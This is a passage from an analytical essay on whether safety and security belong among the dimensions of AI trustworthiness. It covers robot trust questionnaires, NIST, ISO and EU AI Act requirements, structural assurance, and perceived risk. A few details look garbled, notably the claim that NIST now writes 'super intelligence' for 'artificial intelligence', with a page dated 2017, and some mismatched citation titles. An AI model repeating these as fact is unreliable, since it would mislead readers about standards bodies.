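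The performance group is much weaker. A loading of 0.33 means that the shared judgement accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in answers, compared with three quarters for a loading of 0.87. Some of the group's statements have little to do with whether a particular robot does its job well. For example, a person who dreads unemployment may agree that robots can replace more and more human jobs, and that answer would count as trust in the robots' performance.

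This weakness also affects the claim about safety. You and colleagues want to show that people judge safety separately from performance, which requires a good measure of both. If the performance statements measure performance badly, answers to them will correlate only weakly with answers about safety, even if people make a single judgement. You and colleagues acknowledge that the performance statements need revision. However, people answered the same six statements consistently in a later experiment with 130 participants, so the problem may depend partly on the sample or the setting.

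### What the safety statements measure

All seven safety statements describe worries or harms, while none of the relational or performance statements does. The three-way grouping may therefore partly reflect how people respond to alarming statements. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would appear distrustful on safety and trusting on everything else.

The history of the questionnaire makes this explanation more plausible. The original 50 statements included favourable ones about safety, such as that the robot would not leak private information or get hacked, and unfavourable ones about performance, such as that it was incompetent. None of these were kept. You and colleagues had listed selfish motives, an unfavourable statement, under relationships, but it ended up in the safety group with the other unfavourable statements. It comes close to describing a lack of benevolence, since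 a selfish robot would put its own interests before the user's. It also has the lowest loading of the seven, at 0.63.

The favourable statement that a robot at home would give "a sense of security" was grouped with the relational statements, such as those about friendship and relief from loneliness. If the safety group captured everything people think about safety, it should have included this statement. Respondents may have understood the statement as being about comfort or company, so its placement is not decisive. A better test would include favourable and unfavourable statements about all three subjects and check whether the answers still grouped by subject.

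Some of the statements also describe the trustor more than the trustee. A person who feels unsafe at the sight of a robot with a kitchen knife may be generally nervous or may be reacting to the knife. In the 1995 model, neither a person's general propensity to trust nor the danger of the situation is part of trustworthiness. Molan, Saad and colleagues (2025) developed a separate questionnaire for the perceived danger of robots, which covers people's emotional states and sense of physical vulnerability. A high danger score would not by itself show that people think worse of the robot's qualities.

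### An experiment with a broken promise

You and colleagues then tested whether information about safety changes safety trust in particular. They gave 130 people a description of a robot that cooks and cleans, has cameras and microphones, and can upload what it records. After a first round of ratings, everyone read that a software update would make the robot ask permission before any operation involving private data. Half of the participants then read that the robot always asked before uploading photos of the home. The other half read that it sometimes uploaded them without consent. Both groups then rated the robot again. You and colleagues report these averages, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers mean more trust or more willingness to use the robot:

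| | Robot always asked: before | After | Robot sometimes did not ask: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trust | 4.10 | 4.33 | 3.77 | 2.08 |
| Relational trust | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.13 | 2.30 |
| Performance trust | 4.43 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 2.87 |
| Willingness to use | 4.53 | 4.64 | 4.44 | 2.21 |

The scores above come from the 130 human participants. The journal's English table labels them "Study 2b", which could mislead readers because OpenAI's GPT-4o model, not people, filled in the questionnaire in that study. GPT-4o also supplied the answers in the last part of the third study, and neither set of its answers is evidence of how people divide up trust.

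You and colleagues emphasise that good news raised safety trust but did not have a statistically significant effect on relational or performance trust. They conclude that safety trust responds to changes in safety in both directions. But safety trust rose by only 0.23 points, and relational trust rose by 0.14. A significant change in one score and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two changes differ. Performance trust also started at 4.43 out of 5, so it had less room to rise. Before anyone read about the robot's behaviour, the two groups' safety scores already differed by 0.33 points, more than the good news added.

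Bad news lowered all three scores sharply. Relational trust fell by 1.83 points, safety trust by 1.69 and performance trust by 1.51. If safety were a separate judgement, one would expect a story about uploaded photos to lower safety trust the most. You and colleagues suggest that the effect of negative information spreads from one kind of trust to the others. They note that the story did not explain why the robot had failed to ask, so people may have suspected that it worked badly.

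The fall in safety trust was too large to come from fears about privacy alone. Only two of the seven safety statements concern leaked information. Even if everyone had moved from complete trust to complete distrust on both, the average would have fallen by only 1.14 points. People must also have become more worried about physical harm or selfish intentions, although the story mentioned neither. They seem to have formed a worse opinion of the robot in general.

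The story was also as much about integrity as about safety. The robot broke a rule the company had announced, and Mayer and colleagues classed keeping promises under integrity. To check that participants had understood the story, You and colleagues even asked whether the robot now complied better or worse with moral and legal norms. A test that better separated safety from integrity would describe a robot that kept every promise but had a fault that could injure someone.

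Safety trust slightly improved the prediction of whether people would want to use the robot. Changes in overall trust, measured with two general statements, accounted for 91% of the variation in changes in people's willingness to use the robot. Adding safety trust raised this by about two percentage points, and adding the other two kinds of trust raised it by about three more. These gains were statistically significant, so the three groups contain some information that a general question about trust does not capture. A questionnaire designer would have to decide whether the gain justified using 19 statements instead of two.

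### One joint dimension or two

The case so far treats safety and security together. One reason to do so is that people who rely on a system often cannot tell an accident from an attack. If the insulin system recommends a dangerous dose, the nurse does not know whether the glucose meter failed or an intruder changed the reading. The patient needs protection from both. A single dimension could represent the nurse's judgement of whether relying on the system will expose someone to harm, whatever the cause.

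The Chinese language may also encourage combining safety and security. You and colleagues wrote in Chinese, in which *anquan* covers both. The English title of the journal article has "safety trust" and the translated title of the preprint has "security trust" for the same concept. The shared word makes it natural to give one name to a group of statements about both leaks and accidents, but it cannot alone explain why answers to those statements varied together, because the statements describe specific events.

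Mayer and colleagues argue against splitting integrity according to why it is low. A supporter of the joint dimension could similarly argue that accidents and attacks are two reasons for the same low score. But a defender of the three dimensions can use the same argument to put safety under ability, so anyone who wants exactly one new dimension has to explain why accidents are more like attacks than like incompetence.

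The main objection is that a joint dimension combines two things that can move in opposite directions. For example, the login requirement for overriding a dose makes the insulin system more secure but less safe. A joint score might stay the same, and the hospital would not learn that it had exchanged one danger for another. Survey questions have the same problem. Survey designers would call whether an AI system is "safe and secure to use" a double-barrelled question, because a person who thinks the system rarely causes accidents but is easy to hack cannot answer it accurately.

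In another study of household robots, for example, You and colleagues showed 720 people pictures of robots and asked only the seven safety questions. Tall robots scored lower than short ones (2.77 against 3.16), and robots with conspicuous cameras scored lower than those with inconspicuous ones (2.89 against 3.04). Plausibly, height makes people fear for their physical safety and a camera makes them fear for their privacy, but both fears lower the same score. A manufacturer that saw only the score would not know whether to shrink the robot or hide the camera. Hiding the camera would raise safety trust without making anyone's data safer, so it would widen the gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness.

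The seven statements also leave out most of what security means. None mentions an attacker, because the statement about hacking was dropped during selection. A robot that uploads photos without permission is doing what its maker built it to do, whereas security means withstanding attacks by third parties, which can happen however competent and honest the maker is. The safety group therefore combines physical safety with privacy, and its high loadings are little evidence of whether people group accidents with attacks.

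Other researchers separate these concerns. Gillespie and colleagues distinguish malfunctions from malicious use as sources of public concern about AI, although their questionnaire combines "safe" and "secure" in one statement. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, which covers large language models, lists safety, robustness and privacy as three of its eight dimensions.

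Safety trust may also be specific to the home. You and colleagues expect people to be more sensitive there to intrusions on their privacy and threats to their families, and suggest that factory workers would care more about whether a robot follows safety standards and handles emergencies well. In the same issue of the journal, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided trust in humanoid robots at work into emotional and functional trust, with no safety dimension. A hospital measuring safety trust in its insulin system would need to replace the statements about kitchen knives and falling bookshelves with ones about overdoses, missed warnings and falsified glucose readings. It would also have to test again whether nurses' answers to these statements form a separate group.

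## The view from engineering standards: safety and security as required properties

Engineers who write standards for AI treat trustworthiness as a set of testable properties of the system, whether or not the people who rely on it notice them. These properties have included safety and security from the start. Benevolence is not among them because the tradition began with machines that nobody thought had motives.

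### From dependable computing to AI

The approach comes from research on computers that must keep working when parts of them fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted" and divides it into five attributes. Availability is readiness to give correct service, and reliability is continuing to give it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is how easily engineers can repair or modify it. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the keeping of information from people who have no right to it.

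These definitions explain why engineers distinguish safety from reliability. A system's reliability depends on all its failures to give correct service, while its safety depends only on the catastrophic ones. An insulin system that often declines to recommend a dose is unreliable, but it may still be safer than one that almost always recommends a dose and very occasionally recommends a lethal one.

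*Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, had already used "trustworthiness" in a similar sense. It defines a trustworthy networked system as one that does what people require, and nothing else, despite environmental disruptions, user errors and hostile attacks. This definition does not depend on the trustor's opinion of the system.

### The NIST characteristics

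The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied this approach to AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use. The chapter that defines trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics. The last column of the table is a reconstruction, since NIST does not use the 1995 model.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Nearest dimension in the 1995 model |
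|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Doing the intended job accurately and without failure | Ability |
| Safe | Not endangering people, property or the environment | Disputed |
| Secure and resilient | Withstanding attacks and unexpected events | Disputed |
| Accountable and transparent | Giving people information about the system, its outputs and who made which decisions | Integrity |
| Explainable and interpretable | Showing how the system reached an output and what the output means | None |
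| Privacy-enhanced | Limiting intrusion and letting people control their data | Integrity or benevolence |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Dealing with discrimination and unequal access | Integrity |

None of the seven concerns whose interests the system serves, which is the gap that Singh and Singh criticised in companies' lists.

NIST takes its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness published in 2022. A safe system must not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The definition covers danger as well as actual harm, so a tenfold overdose arguably counts against the insulin system even if the nurse catches it in time. Specifying the conditions makes safety testable, but it also lets whoever sets them decide which failures count. If the maker specifies adult patients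 and working glucose meters, an overdose given to a child falls outside the definition.

To improve safety, NIST recommends simulation, testing in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring and a way for people to intervene or shut the system down. It also recommends clear instructions for the organisations that deploy AI, and responsible decisions by those organisations and their users. Safety in this sense depends on the hospital as well as the software. NIST describes all seven characteristics as attributes of a socio-technical system, which is close to Singh and Mayer's wide definition of the trustee.

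"Secure and resilient" covers two related properties. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or keeps working through change and "degrade[s] safely and gracefully" when it has to. If the ward's network fails, a resilient insulin system might tell the nurse to follow the paper protocol instead of calculating doses from old readings. A secure system preserves confidentiality, data integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. NIST treats security as including resilience, along with ways to avoid, respond to and recover from attacks. Its examples of security concerns include data poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by an attacker to make a model err. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, but resilience belongs to both because it involves withstanding accidents such as power cuts as well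 as deliberate intrusions.

NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws them as the base for the other characteristics. Good encryption does not make a system trustworthy if it gets doses wrong. NIST keeps safety separate from this base, whereas someone who thinks that ability covers safety would include it. The two still overlap, because NIST counts robustness towards validity and expects a robust system to minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. An assessor could therefore record the same overdose under both "valid and reliable" and "safe", which is the double counting that defenders of the three dimensions want to avoid.

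NIST warns against systems that have some characteristics of trustworthiness but lack others, such as systems that are highly secure but unfair, or secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. These examples support treating security as separate from ability and integrity. None of NIST's examples describes a system that is accurate, fair and accountable but unsafe, which is the example most needed to justify treating safety as a separate dimension.

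NIST says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which avoids the problem with adding up scores as Singh and Mayer suggest. It also tells organisations to balance the characteristics and accepts that not all of them matter in every setting, but it treats risks of serious injury or death as the most urgent.

NIST is revising the 2023 version of the framework, and in April 2026 it published a plan for a companion document on infrastructure such as power grids. In that plan, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) present greater safety and security as reasons for operators to adopt AI, and also argue that the AI must be worthy of trust. NIST (2026) has also issued a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, open for comment until December 18. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life when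 they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST has begun to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", both in this draft and in the title of its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework keeps its old name.

### The ISO definition

In a 2020 technical report on AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission defined trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, safety and security are part of trustworthiness if stakeholders expect them and someone can check them.

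People who use chatbots and similar tools expect them to be safe and secure. In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025), 379 people rated the importance of 13 standards for applications built on large language models, on a scale from 1 to 100. Privacy (87.3), safety (86.6) and security (86.0) scored highest, well ahead of performance (75.8).

However, people did not always mean what engineers mean by terms such as "safety". Benk and colleagues had first interviewed 12 users about how they would judge whether an application met each standard. The criteria for safety included unbiased output and how the provider handled data. An engineer would classify the first under fairness and the second under privacy or security. Benk and colleagues borrow the phrase "empty vessels" for concepts such as safety and fairness, because different people can give them different meanings.

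Expectations also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Ward staff who have used a bad dosing system for years may expect little of the next one, which could then meet their expectations and still be dangerous. Nurses, patients and the manufacturer's shareholders may expect different things, and the definition does not rank their expectations.

*A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino et al., 2024) illustrates a further difficulty with a robot that pours water. Observers cannot see the qualities that would let the robot fill the glass, so they infer them from its movements. If it moves awkwardly, they are likely to doubt that it will succeed. The paper therefore rewords the ISO definition to make trustworthiness an attribute that results from meeting expectations. It still holds that the system should have the qualities it displays, but its definition drops the requirement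 that anyone verify them. This is a serious loss for an insulin system, because a nurse may take fast, confident recommendations as a sign of accuracy.

### The European requirements

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. This requirement therefore combines safety, security and much of what counts as ability in the 1995 model. The group derived it from the principle of preventing harm. The other six requirements are human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. The guidelines are voluntary, though the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them.

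The Act made part of this binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Makers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change what the system does by poisoning its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

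Safety does not appear in the article's title but is covered by Article 9, which requires makers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the Act, security is therefore a property a system must have, while safety is mainly what such properties protect.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

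The Act sets no figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy or robustness. It relies on standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for the technical detail. Bisconti and colleagues explain that these standards are meant to create a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a maker who follows them has met the corresponding requirements. The standards fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the postponement.

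### Two meanings of "integrity"

In NIST's list of confidentiality, integrity and availability, "integrity" means data integrity rather than the moral quality in the 1995 model. The maker of the insulin system could protect every dosing record against tampering and still lie about a known fault, or it could be honest and fail to notice that an intruder has altered the records. Both kinds of integrity fail if the maker edits the error log before an inspection.

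Writers on trustworthiness do not always make clear what they mean by "integrity". Bisconti and colleagues write about maintaining "the integrity of the decisions" that AI systems make, and on the same page they describe integrity in the 1995 model as moral and just conduct. The first phrase could mean that nobody has altered the decisions or that the decisions are fair.

The ambiguity can mislead anyone who compares assessments. Suppose a security audit and a survey of nurses both give the hospital's insulin system a high score for integrity. The audit shows that the protections against tampering work, and the survey shows that nurses think the maker is honest, but the hospital may conclude that two independent sources agree. The shared word can also make the integrity that NIST mentions under security look like moral integrity, one of the three dimensions. The closest counterparts to moral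 integrity in NIST's list are fairness, accountability and transparency.

### How far the two traditions have mixed

Researchers now draw on both traditions, often in the same paper. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* reviews work from AIES and FAccT, two AI ethics conferences that bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. It found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that mentioned trustworthiness and kept the 43 that did more than call for it. Seven of these used the model of ability, benevolence and integrity, one used the version that adds predictability, and one used the definitions from NIST and ISO. The review grouped all nine under a single theme, although a psychological model and a technical vocabulary serve different purposes.

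The reviewers also looked for the properties in ISO's vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, but security in only four and safety in three. Engineers have demanded safety and security longer than the other properties, yet these two are among the rarest in this literature. The counts are weak evidence about engineering as a whole, since someone who tests AI against attacks would probably publish elsewhere. But they show that researchers can use the language of trustworthy AI and leave out safety and security, the properties that matter most in an insulin system.

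The reviewers also found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers. Surveys, which record only what people believe, were the most common method in the other nine.

The review draws on both traditions. It gives benevolence, integrity and ability as examples of the components of a system's actual trustworthiness, and in the same passage says that researchers typically measure attributes in line with ISO's list. Research on language models also mixes the two. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report that most of the definitions they collected build on the 1995 model, yet the most common terms were transparency, explainability and reliability. One definition adds verifiability to ability, integrity and benevolence.

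### Lists without a principle

The main criticism of the engineering approach is that its lists grow without any rule for what belongs on them. Avižienis and colleagues needed six attributes to cover both dependability and security. NIST lists eleven adjectives under seven headings, and one questionnaire based on a technical benchmark has eight dimensions. Benk and colleagues chose their 13 standards by searching earlier publications for the ones cited most often. This method selects properties that are already popular, and each list it produces adds to their popularity.

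The properties in long lists also overlap. In *Representation of Trustworthiness Components in AI Systems*, Manziuk, Barmak and colleagues split the definitions of 11 components, including trust itself, into parts and counted how many parts each pair shared. The average overlap was about 67%. This is better evidence of careless definitions than of redundant properties, because the figure depends on how the researchers divided each definition, and properties with similar definitions may still need different tests, as Alice's checksum and secret key do.

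Without a principle, a list is also easy to change for political reasons. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention safety or security. Fairness seems more likely to be affected, because NIST defines it partly in terms of equity. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* describes trustworthiness as a concept "shaped by those with the power to define it", and the instruction is a clear example.

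Defenders of the lists can reply that regulators need properties they can verify. An inspector can feed the insulin system false readings, count the dangerous doses and try to break into the server, but has no comparable test for goodwill. Listing safety and security separately also lets a clinical safety team and a security team each do the work they know. The reviewers worry that companies will treat trustworthiness as box-ticking, but they accept that legal requirements help to secure budgets for responsible AI.

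This reply is convincing about why inspectors need a detailed list, but it does not establish which properties belong on it. The insulin system's electricity use, for example, is easy to measure but does not help a nurse decide whether to trust its doses. Safety is also harder to verify than the reply assumes. A thousand correct doses do not rule out a fatal error in the next ten thousand, and the result holds only for the test conditions. The reviewers themselves ask whether safety is too vague for anyone to establish that a system has it. Inspectors can also partly assess benevolence, by reading the maker's sales contracts and finding out what the maker did after earlier reports of harm.

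NIST warns that neglecting the characteristics it lists can make harmful consequences more likely and more severe. This comes close to a principle that a property belongs on the list if its absence increases the risk of harm. Security clearly qualifies. Safety qualifies almost by definition, which makes it look more like the goal of the list than an entry on it. Benevolence would also qualify, since a maker that does not care about patients is more likely to leave a dangerous fault in place.

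## The view that safety and security are causes of trust or part of the risk

Safety and security can affect trust without being part of trustworthiness. A nurse may be more willing to follow the doses an insulin system recommends because the law makes its manufacturer pay for injuries it causes, although the law is not a quality of the manufacturer or its software. Some researchers treat safety and security as antecedents, which raise people's opinion of a system's ability, integrity or benevolence. Others treat them as safeguards that surround the system, or count the fear of accidents and attacks as part of perceived risk. All of these views allow a short list of dimensions that doesn't have to cover every firewall and safety test.

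### Safety technologies as antecedents

Toreini and colleagues start from the techniques that could make machine learning more trustworthy, which they sort into four classes: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. Fairness techniques detect or prevent discrimination, explainability techniques make a model's output understandable, and auditability techniques let outsiders monitor or challenge it. Safety techniques keep a model working as intended when someone attacks it, so in Lin and colleagues' terms they provide security.

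An attacker may want to extract information quietly or to change what the model does. Encryption helps against the first, and methods that find and repair tampered data help against the second. Because these techniques are aimed at attackers, they largely do not address accidents, such as a worn-out glucose meter sending false readings to the insulin system.

Toreini and colleagues then ask which qualities of a technology each class depends on. They take three groups of qualities from earlier work by Siau and colleagues. For safety, they rate the groups as follows:

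| Qualities | What they cover | Importance for safety technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Humane | Whether the technology suits the user's personality, experience and culture, and whether the user can try it out | Less important |
| Environmental | The nature of the task, the surrounding culture and whether the institution behind the technology keeps its promises | Important |
| Technological | Whether the technology performs well, has clear limits and can account for its results | Very important |

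Toreini and colleagues rate technological qualities highest for safety because they associate safety with security and reliability. Fairness depends more on humane and environmental qualities, since people in different cultures and settings judge it differently. The ratings are their own judgement, and no users took part. They do not trace safety to ability, benevolence or integrity. The technological qualities come closest to ability, so the most natural reading is that protection against attack makes a system seem more able, and so makes people more willing to rely on it.

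Protection can increase trust only if people know about it. Toreini and colleagues say that cleaning biased data affects users' trust only once they can see the improvement, perhaps through better results or a news article. Similarly, encrypting the ward's dosing records doesn't increase a nurse's trust until someone tells the nurse about it. A breach can reduce trust, but Toreini and colleagues note that the organisation's response may matter as much as the breach itself, or more. If so, people are partly treating the breach as evidence about the organisation's character, as one would expect if security is a cause of trust.

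However, a technique such as encryption is different from the security it produces. One can call encryption an antecedent of trust and still count security as part of trustworthiness. Toreini and colleagues' definition allows this, because they call a system trustworthy if it has properties that justify trusting it. An insulin system that withstands attack has such a property even if no nurse knows that it does. Their classification therefore supports treating safety *technologies* as antecedents, but it does not settle the status of safety or security.

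### Safeguards around the system

Laws, contracts and guarantees are easier to place outside trustworthiness, because someone other than the trustee often provides or enforces them. Information systems researcher Harrison McKnight and several co-authors call belief in such safeguards "structural assurance". For technology, *Trust in Technology* (McKnight, Carter and Clay, 2009) defines it as the belief that success is likely because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards exist, "regardless of the characteristics of the specific technology".

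They measure opinions of the technology itself separately, under functionality, helpfulness and reliability, which they present as counterparts to ability, benevolence and integrity in people. In their questionnaire about database software, the words "safe" and "secure" appear only under structural assurance, where respondents rate whether consumer-friendly laws help them feel safe using such software and whether legal backing makes them feel secure. None of the statements about the software itself mentions harm or attack.

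On the ward, structural assurance would include the laws on medical devices and a contract requiring the supplier to replace faulty glucose meters. A nurse could have great faith in both but still think poorly of the insulin system.

Encryption is harder to classify. *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2000) lists it with legal protection as a structural assurance. This makes sense for encryption that protects the web as a whole. But if the maker of one insulin system leaves its records unencrypted while its competitors encrypt theirs, the weakness belongs to that system. The paper also mentions Amazon's offer to cover customers' losses from credit card fraud, which may also be a sign of benevolence or integrity because the seller itself makes the promise.

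One good reason to keep external safeguards separate from trustworthiness is that they can make people more willing to rely on someone while lowering their opinion of that person. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, point out that formal controls sometimes have this effect because good behaviour may look like mere compliance. If the law forces a manufacturer to report every fault, the nurse has less to fear but learns little about the manufacturer's honesty. Dietz and Den Hartog, whose work Toreini and colleagues use, go further and do not count confidence as trust if it exists only because regulation or some other deterrent leaves the other party no room to misbehave.

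How much of safety and security this view excludes from trustworthiness depends on who the trustee is. If the software alone is the trustee, a check of unusual doses by a pharmacist the hospital employs is a safeguard around the trustee. Singh and Mayer count the hospital as part of the trustee, so for them the check is part of what the trustee does.

### Perceived security in online shopping

Researchers had studied similar questions on the early web, where customers had to decide whether to give their details to businesses they had never dealt with. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004), in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, asked 343 students at three American universities to imagine that their landlord would not repair a broken air conditioner. The students rated a legal advice website that the researchers had built for the study, first after hearing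 about it and again after using it to look up their rights.

Before hearing about the site, the students had answered questions about structural assurance, meaning their belief that protections such as encryption and law made the web safe. Their answers formed a separate factor from their beliefs about the site's competence, benevolence and honesty. The two correlated at only about 0.2, both before and after the students saw the site. Structural assurance still predicted trust, but weakly. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of 0.11 to 0.20 standard deviations in trust, depending on the kind of trust and the other variables in the model. Once students had visited the site, its perceived quality predicted their beliefs about the business far better, with a coefficient of 0.68.

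These results fit the view that safeguards are separate from trustworthiness, but the study was likely to find a separation because it asked about safeguards on the web in general and about the competence and honesty of one business. It does not show whether students would have distinguished the site's *own* security from its competence.

McKnight and colleagues also did not test whether structural assurance affected willingness to rely on the site through beliefs about the business. A strict antecedent would work through those beliefs. If structural assurance also affected willingness directly, it could be a missing dimension of trustworthiness or an influence from outside it. In the plan they published in 2000, they predicted that structural assurance would have both direct and indirect effects before people visited a site, but only indirect effects afterwards. The 2004 study related structural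 assurance to beliefs and to willingness in separate analyses, so it cannot distinguish direct from indirect effects.

Some students saw a large seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy policies, or from an association of trial lawyers. Neither seal had a significant effect on trust, although 83% correctly reported seeing each one. Many students did not know what the TRUSTe seal meant, and many suspected that the business only wanted to appear to protect privacy. McKnight and colleagues also note that neither seal dealt directly with security, which mattered to more of the students than privacy did. Similarly, a certificate that a hospital puts on its insulin system might not increase trust, even if it reflects real testing.

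In *A trust-based consumer decision-making model in electronic commerce* (2008), Kim, Ferrin and Rao also found that a seal did not strongly influence trust. Security concerns, privacy concerns, the quality of a site's information and the company's reputation did. One possible reason for the difference from the legal advice study is that the students in that study bought nothing and so had no card details to lose.

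Later reviews confirmed that perceived security and trust are associated. *A Meta-analysis of Online Trust* (Kim, 2015) combined 150 studies from 120 papers and found a statistically significant relationship between the two, though the relationships it analyzed varied across studies. *A Meta-analysis of Online Trust Relationships in E-commerce* (Kim and Peterson, 2017) found that some of the relationships it examined depended on the kind of questions researchers used to measure trust.

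Both reviews call the predictors of trust "antecedents", which implies that they cause trust, but a correlation cannot establish that. Perceived security would also correlate with trust if it were a dimension of trustworthiness, as perceived ability does. The correlation depends, too, on the questions used to measure trust. If a trust questionnaire asks whether a site is safe, answers about security would predict "trust" partly because the trust score already includes answers about safety.

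*Building Trust and Cybersecurity Awareness in Saudi Arabia* (Alshammari and Al-Mamary, 2025) used the same framework to study AI products in the home. It found that trust in institutions predicted trust in specific smart-home devices. Trust in the devices and awareness of cybersecurity each predicted whether people intended to adopt them. Security therefore entered this model partly as the user's knowledge, a third possible location besides the device and its surroundings. That knowledge is not a dimension of the device's trustworthiness.

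### Danger as part of perceived risk

In the 1995 model, people weigh trust against perceived risk before they act. If perceived risk already includes the fear of being harmed or hacked, trustworthiness does not need to include it too.

Some research on online shopping has divided the two in this way. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (2002), also by McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, attributes customers' hesitation to uncertainty about how the seller will behave and to the perceived risk that hackers will steal their information. But researchers disagreed on how trust and risk fit together. *Trust and risk in consumer acceptance of e-services*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, describes their proposed models as contradictory.

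People asked about AI also use "risky" for the stakes of a task. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people pairs of fictional AI products and asked which they would trust more and why. In one pair, the first product recommended restaurants and the second investments. One respondent wrote that it was "more risky" to rely on AI for stock trading. This comment may reflect the larger losses from a bad investment rather than the quality of the software. Inie classed such unspecific mentions of risk as reasons for not wanting a product, but treated security as part of an "OPSEC rationale", named after the military term for operational security, which was one of four lines of reasoning about whether a product was trustworthy.

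#### The double-counting problem

A model that adds safety to trustworthiness and still includes perceived risk may count the same fear twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse rates the insulin system on a scale from 1 to 7 and gives it 6 each for ability, integrity and benevolence. The average, 6, serves as the nurse's level of trust. The nurse rates the perceived risk at 5, partly out of fear that the system will recommend an overdose. Trust exceeds risk by 1, so the nurse gives the recommended dose.

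Now the hospital adds a question about safety, and the same fear leads the nurse to answer 2. The average score is (6 + 6 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 5, which no longer exceeds the risk. The model now predicts that the nurse will not rely on the system, although neither the system nor the nurse's opinion of it has changed.

Suppose also that the fear of an overdose accounts for 2 of the 5 points of risk. The hospital could then remove it from the risk score and count it only under safety:

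| Where the fear counts | Average trustworthiness | Perceived risk | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Risk and safety | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety only | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The nurse relies on the system if the fear counts once, in either trustworthiness or risk, but not if it counts in both. Averaging has the same weakness as adding up the scores in Singh and Mayer's grid. Even the lowest possible safety score, 1, would lower average trustworthiness only to 4.75. An assessor who moved danger from the risk score into an average could therefore make a dangerous system look acceptable.

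The 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues has no such formula. It does not weight the dimensions equally or put trust and risk on a common scale, and trust also depends on the nurse's general propensity to trust. The overlap would cause a different problem in a statistical analysis. If safety and risk scores rise and fall together because both reflect one fear, the analysis cannot reliably separate their contributions to trust.

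#### Risk describes the situation and safety the system

Supporters of a safety dimension can reply that the nurse's fear of a bad recommendation should not have been counted in the risk score. The 1995 model excludes the particular trustee's traits from perceived risk, including a tendency to recommend overdoses.

According to this reply, the example double-counts only because the question is vague. A nurse who is asked "How risky is it to follow this dose?" may think about the patient and the software together. The hospital could instead ask separately how badly a wrong dose would hurt this patient and how likely the system is to recommend one. If the nurse still answered 5 for risk and 2 for safety, the two scores would measure different things, and the lower margin would be a reasonable warning.

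Suppose one AI system recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases and another does so once in 10,000. The dose would do a given patient the same harm whichever system recommended it, but the first system is ten times as likely to recommend it. Someone who counted all danger as part of the situation could not record this difference.

Wisniewski and colleagues compare outcomes with and without the AI, which also supports the reply. In this comparison, an overdose that the system recommends counts against its trustworthiness rather than as risk. They add that a person's tolerance for risk can affect both judgements. A cautious nurse may be pessimistic about both the system and the alternative, so a correlation between the two scores does not prove that they measure the same danger.

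Security depends partly on the situation, such as how many criminals are attacking hospitals and how much stolen records sell for, and partly on the system's ability to keep attackers out. During a wave of attacks, every hospital faces more risk even though its software is no worse than before. Theft by hackers can therefore be classed under perceived risk, as in the 2002 paper on online shopping, even though security is also partly a property of the system.

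The reply convincingly places a system's own dangers within trustworthiness, but it does not show that they require a new dimension. A defender of the three existing dimensions can still classify frequent overdoses as a lack of ability.

### "Trustworthy" as a name for anything desirable

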